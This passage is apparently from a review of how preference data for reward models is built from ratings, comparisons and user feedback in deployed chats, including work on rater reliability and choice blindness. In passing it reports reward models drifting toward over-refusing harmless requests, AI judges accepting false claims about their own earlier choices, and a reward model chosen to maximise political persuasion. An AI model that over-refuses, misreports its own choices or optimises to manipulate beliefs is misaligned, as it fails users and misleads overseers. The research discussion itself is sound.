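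The two studies also measure agreement differently. If two responses have equal ratings but annotators call one "slightly better", Bansal and colleagues count a full disagreement, while the correlation Wang and colleagues use hardly changes. Wang and colleagues also averaged the most similar labels, which removes much of the noise.

Differences in the responses probably mattered as well. Bansal and colleagues used responses from a single model, and about 80% were rated above 4, so many of the pairs were close. Wang and colleagues seem to have used models of differing strength, so their responses probably varied more in quality.

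Even without noise, people may rate one option higher and choose the other. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated it with gambles in 1971. Many people chose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, yet put a higher price on the gamble with the large win.

Reversals can also occur when the question stays the same and only the presentation changes. In a 1996 experiment by Christopher Hsee, people who saw only one of two dictionaries offered more if it was the 10,000-entry copy in perfect condition than if it was the 20,000-entry copy with a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. The number of entries means little to most people until they can compare it with another dictionary's.

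Completeness could work the same way in AI responses. A reader may not notice that an answer about a medicine leaves out a side effect until another answer mentions it, and in that case a direct comparison gives a better label than separate ratings.

But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that direct comparisons amplify subtle and often unimportant differences in tone or style, and that they can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. When the two methods disagree, the comparison may therefore be wrong. Separate ratings may also be closer to the experience of chat users, who usually see one response at a time.

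### Newer tests

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied judgments of paintings instead of AI responses. Fifteen experts rated Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and, after a two-day break, the same experts compared pairs of the same paintings. The researchers converted each expert's ratings into preferences and measured how well the experts agreed with each other. Agreement was lower for converted ratings (kappa = 0.306) than for direct comparisons (kappa = 0.373). All five experts on a panel gave the same label in 28.7% of converted pairs and 42.4% of direct comparisons.

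These results suggest that conversion makes labels noisier. They don't show how often an expert's ratings and choices contradicted each other, because Zhao and colleagues measured agreement only within each method.

Recent tests with AI judges support the view that conversion loses more pairs to ties than it reverses. *PersEvalBench* (2026) used 403 pairs in which one response appropriately used what the user had said before and the other contained a deliberate error. When five AI judges scored the responses separately from 1 to 5, they put 63.0% of pairs in the right order and tied 35.9%, so about 1% were reversed. Direct comparison was right 89.0% of the time. Pairs of ordinary responses, without a deliberate error, would probably produce more reversals.

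The number of ties varies greatly between judges. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) measured how often AI judges, rating on a five-point scale, gave a strictly higher score to the response that GPT-4 preferred. One judge did so for 50.1% of pairs and another for 16.9%.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that four AI judges' scores conflicted with their direct comparisons in 23% to 37% of pairs, counting pairs tied by only one method as conflicts. Conflicts became less common as the rating scale went from 5 points to 10 and then 100.

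Converted AI scores can also predict human choices fairly well. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of AI systems for caregiving, the converted scores matched the majority human preference in 81.3% of 400 pairs.

Human ratings seem safest to convert into preferences when the gap between them is wide. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people compared how well captions described images. Their majority choice matched the order of existing ratings in every pair, but many of the pairs had large rating gaps.

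Direct comparisons are noisy too, which limits how closely any converted label can match them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time.

### When to convert and when to compare

Converting ratings to preferences is safest when the same person rated both responses side by side and the ratings differ widely. In PRISM's opening turns, each user rated the responses side by side, but users giving thumbs-up ratings in an ordinary chat usually see one response at a time. Wang and colleagues' annotators often preferred one of two equally rated responses, so developers should also be wary of encoding equal ratings as ties if the scale is coarse.

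If the ratings are comparable across raters and prompts, a developer can also train a regression model directly on them instead of converting them. This approach did as well on RewardBench as training on comparisons.

Direct comparisons are worth collecting when the reward model has to choose between similar answers, such as several samples from one strong model. Wu's experiments suggest that labels on close pairs have a large influence in reward-model training. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the pairs responsible for most of the inconsistency in AI judges often matter least for recovering a ranking, but this is less reassuring for training a reward model than for ranking a few models.

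Whether rating or comparing takes less work depends on the number of responses per prompt. Zhao and colleagues' experts spent about 7 hours rating paintings and 108 hours comparing them, largely because each set of 50 paintings produced 612 pairs. Comparing two responses takes one judgement and rating them takes two, but comparing every pair among ten responses takes 45 judgements and rating them takes ten.

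However, comparing every pair is often unnecessary. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) shows that producing a fine-grained ranking takes fewer judgements with well-chosen pairwise comparisons than with discrete ratings, even if nobody makes mistakes.

Developers can combine the methods by collecting ratings for every response and comparisons only for pairs with equal or nearly equal ratings. In about 27% of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, so comparing only those pairs would cut the number of comparisons by about three quarters.

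A small pilot can show whether direct comparisons are worth collecting. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) recommends collecting a few judgements of each kind and estimating their noise, because comparisons are better only if they are sufficiently less noisy than ratings. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) derives a similar condition and shows that it doesn't depend on the number of judgements or items.

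For preference pairs, the developer should use the pilot to count ties and reversals separately at each rating gap, and have people repeat some comparisons to measure how consistent their choices are. If converted ratings and direct comparisons both give a winner in 200 independent pairs, and the winners differ in 10% of them, the margin of error on that rate is about 4 percentage points. The developer can use the results to set the minimum rating gap or the soft labels.

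## Ratings of whole conversations and feedback given in use

In ordinary use, an AI system usually gives one response per turn, and most people either rate nothing or leave a single score. A developer who wants preference pairs from these dialogues therefore has no second response to the same message to use as the rejected one, and can't tell from a score for a whole conversation which turn led to it.

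### Why two conversations don't make a pair

Suppose Maria plans a holiday with an assistant and gives the conversation five stars. Tom asks the same assistant about a refused insurance claim and gives that conversation two. A developer who needs more preference pairs might pair these conversations, labelling Maria's "chosen" and Tom's "rejected".

Write each rating as the quality of the responses, plus an effect of the subject, plus an effect of the user. The numbers could be

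Maria: 3 + 1 + 1 = 5,

Tom: 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.

The responses were equally good, so the three-star gap comes entirely from holidays being more pleasant than insurance disputes and Maria being a more generous rater than Tom. If the same person had rated both responses in the same context, both effects would cancel out.

A reward model trained on such pairs can reduce its loss by giving higher rewards to anything about holidays. If holiday conversations get the higher rating in 90% of the pairs, a model that recognises only the subject will be 90% accurate on held-out pairs of the same kind. It would do no better than chance at choosing between two answers to Tom's question. It could do worse, because it may learn to reward features that tend to accompany the subject, such as the cheerful tone of travel advice, and then score a cheerful answer to Tom above a correct one.

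### Feedback in the next message

People who never press a rating button may still react to a response in their next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts these reactions into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, correcting it, and asking for something the response left out.

Estimates of how common such feedback is vary widely, even for the same source. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their logs. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, and found that 17% were negative, 1% were positive and 82% expressed no clear feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in the user's second message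 in 30 of them. They count a rephrased request as feedback, which probably explains much of the difference. Both studies found that praise is rare.

### Treating a complaint as a rejection

If someone complains about a response, a developer can label that response "rejected" and generate another to be "chosen". Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, did this with about 11,000 WildChat complaints. They generated each new response with the model they were training, giving it the conversation, including the complaint and an instruction to improve. They then trained the model on the pairs with DPO and repeated the process with new responses from the updated model.

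The method assumes, without checking each pair, that the new response is better than the one the user complained about. On WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, it raised the score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 55.1 to 58.4. A competing method made the opposite assumption, using responses that had satisfied users as "chosen" and the model's own responses as "rejected". It lowered the score to 47.2 after one round and 44.0 after two.

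The contrast may partly reflect the difference between the models rather than the complaints. The WildChat responses came from 2023 versions of ChatGPT, and the newer Qwen model could probably beat many of them, including some that users had praised. Labelling the new response "chosen" would then usually be right even without a complaint. Running the same method on responses that drew no complaint would show how much the complaints contribute.

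### WildFeedback as a full pipeline

The complaints came from an earlier dataset by Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, who also used what people said to write the missing response. They started with 148,715 WildChat conversations of more than one turn and used OpenAI's GPT-4o for most of the work:

1. GPT-4o checks every user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision.
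2. The conversation up to the criticised response becomes the context.
3. The criticised response becomes the rejected one.
4. GPT-4o summarises what the user wanted, for example concise and direct answers.
5. GPT-4o writes a new response with this summary as an instruction, along with a reminder to be safe. This becomes the chosen response.

The result was 20,281 pairs. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in only 5,447.

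To check the first step, Shi and colleagues had experts label 50 conversations and compared their labels with GPT-4o's. When GPT-4o marked a message as dissatisfied, it was right 83% of the time, but it found only 48% of the dissatisfied messages. The experts agreed with each other only slightly more than GPT-4o agreed with them (a kappa of 0.54 against 0.50). Complaints that GPT-4o misses never become preference pairs, so the dataset may contain too large a share of blunt complaints.

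A reward model could also learn to score responses by recognising which model wrote them, because GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and an older ChatGPT model wrote every rejected one. He and colleagues suspected the same problem in their own experiment. Shi and colleagues made a second version in which the model to be trained wrote both responses and saw the user's preferences only when writing the chosen one. Small models followed those preferences only about half the time, compared with over 70% for GPT-4o, so the researchers discarded the pairs that failed a check.

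Training on the GPT-4o version raised the AlpacaEval score of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3% to 34.9%. Training on GPT-4o responses to UltraFeedback prompts, with no user feedback, raised it to 32.5%, so roughly three quarters of the gain didn't depend on what users had said. Qwen 2 scored slightly higher with the UltraFeedback data than with the user-feedback data (40.6% against 39.4%).

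The user feedback made more difference on held-out conversations in which people had complained. With GPT-4o as the judge, a Llama 3 model trained on WildFeedback beat one trained on UltraFeedback 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8% of the time. When the judge also saw a summary of what the user wanted, the win rate rose to 50.8%.

### Whether the content of a complaint helps

Liu, Zhang and Choi separated the value of the complaint from the value of a better writer. GPT-4o-mini wrote new responses to messages whose original response had drawn negative feedback. In one version it saw only the user's message, and in the other it also saw the original response and the feedback. For comparison, it also wrote responses to randomly chosen messages. The researchers then fine-tuned two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new responses. These are the results for the WildChat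 data:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random messages, new response | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Criticised turns, feedback hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Criticised turns, feedback shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |
| Original responses labelled good or bad | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |

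Showing the feedback gave the best scores on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people. On the harder WildBench, showing the feedback did worse than hiding it and left Vicuna with a lower score than it started with. Choosing criticised turns instead of random ones didn't help on WildBench either. Liu, Zhang and Choi conclude that feedback from real use is a noisy training signal.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They took strong responses to 500 difficult prompts and planted mistakes in them, such as a reversed condition in code or a missing crucial detail. Two models then revised the responses with and without feedback describing how to fix the mistake. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 95.6% of the mistakes with feedback and 86.3% without it. The smaller one, Qwen3-8B,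 fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. In a test using 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, the larger model's rates were 89% with feedback and 70% without it, and the smaller model's were 53% and 26%.

Yet when a stronger model judged the larger model's two revisions of the planted mistakes, it preferred the one written without feedback 37.8% of the time and the one written with feedback 27.2%, and called the rest ties. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at the real conversations where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem. The judge picked the corrected response in 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which the judge seems to have favored. The judge was also less accurate on mistakes that a model couldn't fix unaided, which are the cases where feedback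 is most needed.

The evidence is much stronger for the planted mistakes than for the real conversations. The researchers knew what the planted mistakes were, and their automatic check of whether a revision had fixed them agreed well with human annotators (a kappa of 0.81). On real feedback, kappa was only 0.24. That check also favours a model that has read the feedback, because it measures whether a revision addressed the feedback.

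In both studies, AI judges often preferred the response written without feedback. When Liu, Zhang and Choi compared responses directly on the other dataset they used, a reward model preferred the one written with feedback only 19% of the time, or 48% when it could see the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give a good reason not to take this as proof that the feedback was useless.

Their explanation doesn't fit the training results as well. GPT-4 scored both benchmarks with the same instructions, and the feedback raised scores on one while lowering them on the other. Judges may miss more on harder tasks, but Mistral's drop from 51.7 to 31.8 is large. Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised responses, so they haven't shown that a model trained on the feedback would improve.

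Another problem with training is that a revision may suit only the user who gave the feedback. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a vegan recipe is the right revision. But if that recipe becomes the chosen response to the original request, the model learns to give vegan recipes to people who asked only for pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues use this example to explain why they removed feedback that wouldn't apply to other people asking the same thing. Their filter kept 47.9% of the real feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi trained on negative feedback without such a filter, and they suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely.

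So a complaint can be very useful for repairing one response and still make a poor training pair. Developers can apply the same filter before building pairs, or add the user's later requirement to the context of both responses. If they use an AI judge to check the pairs, they should include the complaint in its input, because otherwise it may discard the pairs in which the complaint mattered most.

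### Scoring a response by the likely reaction

Instead of waiting for a reaction, a developer can estimate how likely a satisfied one would be. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, wrote 30 positive follow-ups, such as "That makes perfect sense!", and 30 negative ones, such as "That makes no sense!" A language model then takes the user's place and computes how probable each follow-up is after a given response:

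score = average log p(positive follow-up) − average log p(negative follow-up).

A response with averages of −8 and −11 gets a score of 3, while another response to the same prompt with averages of −9 and −10 gets a score of 1. The developer samples several responses to a prompt, pairs the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one, and drops ties. Training on these pairs raised the AlpacaEval score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 4.45 percentage points.

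This fills the first gap completely, since both responses in each pair are new and share the same context. However, no real user takes part, so the method assumes that a language model can predict how people would react, and that a satisfied reaction means a good response. Zhang and colleagues improved the predictions by training on 100,000 pieces of feedback. These were critiques from UltraFeedback that another model had rewritten in the first person, used because real follow-ups would have been expensive to clean. A developer with real dialogues could test the predictions by checking whether low-scoring responses drew more complaints.

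### Spreading a conversation score over turns

When the only label is a score at the end, the developer has to decide how much of it each turn deserves, which is known as *credit assignment*. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) assumes that the score is the sum of a reward for each turn and trains a model to minimise

loss = (conversation score − sum of predicted turn rewards)².

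A single conversation's score doesn't show how much each turn contributed. If two turns together earned 5 points, rewards of 1 and 4 fit as well as 4 and 1, and the loss changes both rewards by the same amount. The model can learn which turns contributed more only from many conversations, for example if those with a clarifying question tend to score higher. Subjects and users also differ between conversations, so Maria and Tom's problem applies here too.

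Adding up rewards also makes the length of a conversation matter. A score of 5 averages 2.5 per turn over two turns but 0.5 over ten, so responses in long conversations look worse even if the user was just as happy. Matching the score to the average of the turn rewards instead of their sum would avoid this.

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) has a language model read the whole conversation and its final score, then assign points to each turn that must add up to that score. In one version, the model also receives information about the listener's facial expressions and tone of voice. This method can work on a single conversation, but it assumes that the model's points reflect which turns mattered to the user.

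Measuring the user's state after every turn would remove most of the guesswork in scoring individual replies. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional conversations, updates a simulated user's mood and willingness to engage after each reply and uses the change as that reply's reward. Real people would have to answer a question after every turn, which would interrupt the conversation.

Another option is to generate several responses at every turn and compare those that share a context. *MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional support dialogues, points out that the number of branches grows exponentially. If each response is continued with four more, a five-turn dialogue that starts with four responses needs 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 responses. PRISM avoided this by continuing only the top-rated response.

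The score for a conversation can be the change in a person's opinion instead of a rating of quality. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained this way. Adults in the UK reported how strongly they agreed with political statements before and after a conversation in which a language model tried to persuade them. The researchers used 56,283 such conversations with GPT-4o, covering 707 issues, to fine-tune another copy of GPT-4o to predict the change in belief at each turn, given the dialogue so far. In later conversations, a language model generated at least 12 possible responses at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Nobody had to compare or rate responses, and alternative responses were generated only after the reward model was trained.

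### Training without pairs

A developer can also leave the first gap unfilled and train on single responses labelled good or bad, such as by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI included such clicks in the training for a 2025 update to GPT-4o. KTO, the best-known method of this kind, trains a language model directly, making good responses more likely and bad ones less likely. It improved Mistral, but it barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered Vicuna's WildBench score (last row of the table above). *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) proposes an alternative that compares each response with a learned reference point in place of the missing second response.

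Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on responses from WildChat, using the user's follow-up message to label each one as explicit rejection (1), error correction (2), positive engagement (3) or explicit satisfaction (4). They dropped ambiguous messages, which left 186,000 labelled responses. The model estimates the probabilities that a response deserves more than a 1, more than a 2 and more than a 3, and the reward is one plus their sum. For example, probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30 give a reward of 3.05.

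Because praise is rare, the researchers counted a relevant follow-up question as positive engagement. That is a strong assumption, since people also ask follow-up questions when a response is unclear.

The larger of their two models scored 86.0% on RewardBench, below most of the reward models trained on pairs that it was compared with. But it had the highest score, 69.7%, on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response is often more polished. Both tests compare responses to the same prompt, so the model must have learned something about responses and not only about subjects.

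Peng and colleagues also found that their model was much better than pairwise models at telling well-received responses from badly received ones across different conversations. They take this as evidence that its scores mean the same thing across conversations. The result could also partly reflect the model having learned which subjects people complain about, as with holidays and insurance. A developer can check this by repeating the test within each subject.

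A few unfair complaints can make a reward model much worse at recognizing proper refusals. Some users objected when a model rightly refused a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find and correct 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. With the correction, the smaller model preferred the proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5%. But the correction also lowered accuracy on harmless requests that deserve an answer from 97.0% to 72.0%, a drop that gets little attention in the paper.

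### Who leaves feedback

All these methods learn from users who chose to react. *DRIFT* cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give explicit feedback, and notes that those who do often hold extreme opinions. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and 1% of the satisfied users and 4% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating. The developer receives eight good ratings and eight bad ones, so the system appears to satisfy half of its users when it actually satisfies 80%.

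Positive feedback is also biased. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that the prompts behind it were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models for answering requests the models should have refused.

A lack of feedback is also hard to interpret, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. They study actions such as copying a response, and assume that people copy one only if they like it and are in the habit of copying that kind of response. Suppose people like 700 of 1,000 factual answers and 700 of 1,000 replies in casual chat, but copy 60% of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the chat replies they like. They would then copy 420 factual answers and 35 chat replies. A developer who treats every uncopied response as bad would conclude that almost all the chat replies are bad, even though people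 liked 69% of the uncopied chat replies and 48% of the uncopied factual answers.

The method trains one model to predict whether the user liked a response and another to predict whether the user would act on it. Together, the models estimate the probability that a response the user didn't copy was good. In tests on three datasets of explicit ratings, with most of the feedback artificially hidden, the method recovered the original labels better than treating missing feedback as rejection. On UltraFeedback, it explained 52% of the variation in the labels, compared with 15% for that alternative.

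The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that these estimates are already correct, which is difficult to guarantee because copying reveals only the product of the two probabilities. If users copy 42% of some type of response, they may like 70% and copy 60% of those, or like 60% and copy 70% of those. The experiments also simulated users' silence, so they don't show how well the method handles real users.

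A simpler correction is to weight each rating by the inverse of the probability that its author would leave one. If 4% of experts and 1% of beginners rate responses, a beginner's rating counts four times as much as an expert's. This works only if the beginners who leave ratings resemble those who don't. It can't fix the example with 800 satisfied users if users' satisfaction determines whether they respond, because the developer doesn't know how satisfied the users who didn't respond were.

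The developer can ask a random sample of users to rate a randomly chosen response, and record who declines. Some people will still refuse, but whether they are asked no longer depends on how they felt about the response. Showing these users a second response to the same message would also supply the missing alternative, so even a small sample would give the developer real preference pairs for testing the constructed ones.

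## Whether the same person gives the same rating twice

Inviting a random sample of users to rate responses removes the bias from who chooses to give feedback, but each rating is still a single measurement, and the same person might rate the same response differently a week later. *Reliability* is how closely the two ratings would match, and it limits how much a developer can trust any pair built from ratings. In the running example, the rater gave A an 82 and B a 79. If they could easily have given A a 70 on another day, the label preferring A over B is close to random.

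### What unreliable ratings cost

Suppose each rating is the person's settled judgement plus an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If the settled judgements of two responses differ by d, the observed gap is d plus the difference between two errors, which has a standard deviation of s√2. The pair gets the wrong label when the errors push the gap below zero:

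P(reversed) = Φ(−d / (s√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Earlier examples assumed an error of 5 points. Larger errors are much more costly:

| Real difference | Reversed if s = 5 | Reversed if s = 10 | Reversed if s = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 34% | 42% | 44% |
| 10 points | 8% | 24% | 32% |
| 30 points | Almost never | 2% | 8% |

The cost over a whole dataset also depends on how much the responses differ. Researchers often express reliability as a fraction:

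R = variance of settled judgements / (variance of settled judgements + s²).

Under these assumptions, R is also the expected correlation between a first and a second rating. If settled judgements have a standard deviation of 20 and s is 15, R is 400/625, or 0.64. If the judgements are also normally distributed, the share of wrong labels among all converted pairs is arccos(√R)/π, or about 20%. A reward model that ranked every pair by the rater's settled judgements would agree with only about 80% of the labels, so 75% accuracy on such pairs would be close to the best possible. With R = 0.9, about 10% of the labels would be wrong.

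A normal distribution underestimates how often very large mistakes happen. With s = 15, it predicts that the preference for A (82) over D (12) would be reversed about once in 2,000 pairs. If 5% of ratings are lapses that can land anywhere on the scale, the chance of a reversal rises to about 1.5%. A minimum rating gap can't filter out these reversals, because a lapse often creates a large gap.

If a person in a bad mood rates everything ten points lower, the gap between two responses rated in the same sitting stays the same. Comparing single ratings across days therefore overstates the noise in such pairs. A better test is to have the person rate all the responses in a turn again and compare the gaps between ratings across the two occasions.

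Few researchers have directly measured whether people repeat their own ratings of AI responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They chose the same side in 73.9% of the 46 comparisons where they had first called a response "much better", and in 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". Changing to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat. With so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance, but it led the researchers to test their models only on the "much better" pairs.

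### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check whether ratings reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They searched two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. The dataset has no AI responses, so its ratings apply only to requests.

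Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were.

Someone can rate the same response 15 points differently on two occasions and still have a preference between responses. With s = 15, two ratings of the same response would differ by at least 15 points 48% of the time, but the same rater would put responses 30 points apart in the right order 92% of the time. If every PRISM pair were an exact repeat and errors were normally distributed, a rate of 19.9% would imply an s of only about 8.

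But only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM were exact repeats, with identical prompts and responses. An appendix gives a much higher inconsistency rate for PRISM, about 55% of 43,933 pairs. Those pairs appear to be matched on prompts alone, so they would include different responses to the same message, which people have good reason to rate differently.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In about 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the person rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

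The three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged equivalent are a better test. People's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 24% of cases for this pair, compared with 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives. However, the average ratings of the two reactor prompts also differed by 15 points, so many people may have seen a real difference between them.

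### Four explanations for an inconsistent rating

To find out why ratings change, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the inconsistent PRISM cases to 44 in which the same person had rated the same response, from the same model, to the same message. They sorted these into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no real preference | 25 | A reply to "Hello" rated 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
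| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The person misread the response or the task | 4 | A response that only repeated the user's message, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the interface or screen raters |
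| Genuine but unsettled preference | The person cares but hasn't made up their mind | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | Use for training |

The 44 cases can't show how often people are inconsistent, because the researchers selected identical responses whose scores differed by at least 15 points. The percentages only describe how common each kind of failure was among those cases.

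The term "non-attitude" comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions correlated only weakly over time. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that greetings and thank-yous produce the same behaviour. They classed all 18 inconsistent ratings of such generic exchanges as non-attitudes. This follows almost directly from their method, because their main test for a non-attitude was whether the coder could imagine a stable preference about the content. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same ratings.

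PRISM's design allows other explanations for the differing ratings. Kirk and colleagues showed participants two samples from the same model at every turn after the first, and short replies such as "You're welcome!" can easily be identical. Some of the repeats may therefore have appeared side by side, where a participant might have moved one slider because they thought they were expected to rate the two differently. The matched replies could also follow different earlier turns, and a polite closing line may deserve a better rating after good advice than after bad.

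The categories are still useful for deciding what to do. If a rater has no preference between two greetings, more careful training on that pair can't recover one. If the rater wavers between finding an answer balanced and finding it evasive, asking about balance and evasiveness separately might give steadier ratings.

### Whether inconsistent raters change the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. Nobody had rated the prompts twice, so the filter used a substitute for reliability. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or harm to children, the researchers calculated

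inconsistency = variance of ratings within the theme / expected variance for random prompts.

The expected variance came from random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

This measure can make careful raters look inconsistent. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so someone who distinguishes sharply between mild and severe prompts on one theme will have a high variance.

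The researchers split the raters at the median into a consistent half and an inconsistent half. They repeatedly drew five people per prompt and recorded a verdict of "harmful" when at least three of the five ratings were above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, 28 of 150. Removing only the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of the verdicts. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many of those changes came from the smaller pool rather than from consistency.

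The more consistent half also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The paper presents this as the shift caused by filtering, but removing half the raters would move the overall average by only about half as much. Still, the difference suggests that the two groups weren't making random errors around the same judgement. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid it by recruiting people with particular traits.

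### Objections to the argument

Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections, including that existing statistical models can already handle noisy raters, for example by estimating a separate error rate for each person. They reply that an absent preference, a wavering one and a misread response need different treatment, and that a single noise term can't separate them. They add that the errors lean towards leniency, which ordinary noise models don't account for. This second reply depends on the within-theme measure and is weaker than the first.

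Ghafouri and colleagues agree that random errors average out over many labels, but argue that errors caused by wording or by what stands out will not. This is their answer to the possible objection that reward models already work well because errors average out. They also argue that clearer instructions and attention checks would not be enough to fix inconsistency, because it persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with content and wording. Carelessness explains some of it, and they attribute four of the 44 cases to confusion or inattention.

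On cost, they argue that even a small set of repeated items gives useful information, though nobody knows how few would be enough. They answer the objection that developers increasingly train on tasks with checkable answers by arguing that human judgements remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

The researchers concede most to the objection that the problem may be rare or harmless in practice. They did not train a reward model on filtered ratings, and they say it is still unknown whether filtering would improve one.

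### Choices that people don't recognise

Wu instead tested whether people notice when someone replaces their choice. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, a new page showed the selected response and asked for a reason. Four times per participant, the page showed the rejected response under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the swaps.

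Some participants defended the response they had rejected. One had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, but after the swap praised the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, for being specific and accurate.

An unnoticed swap doesn't show that the original choice was random. Participants saw both responses when they chose, but the next page showed only one. They may have had a good reason for their choice but forgotten which response they picked, or trusted the page over their memory. In 34.5% of the swaps, participants reported no problem but gave a written reason that fitted their original choice. Only 21% of the reasons clearly drew on the swapped response, and most of the rest were too vague to trace to either response.

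The experiment also doesn't measure reliability, because Wu didn't ask participants to compare the same pairs again and leaves this to future work. Someone could miss every swap and still choose the same response each time they compared a pair. Participants matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not much better than chance, but that measures agreement between different people.

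The experiment shows that a reason written after a choice is poor evidence that the recorded label is correct. If a software error stores the wrong response as chosen, a confirmation page may not reveal it. The error might also affect later ratings, since earlier experiments with faces and political attitudes found that swaps could change people's later choices.

AI judges can also accept false statements about which response they chose. When Wu calmly told 15 language models that they had chosen the other response, nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, but they could reread their own reasoning. When Wu had DeepSeek-R1 record only its choice, not its reasoning, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

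### How accuracy hides unstable labels

The Bradley-Terry model explains why swapped training labels barely lowered the accuracy of Wu's reward models. If people choose A over B with probability p and a share e of the labels is swapped at random, A now wins with probability

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

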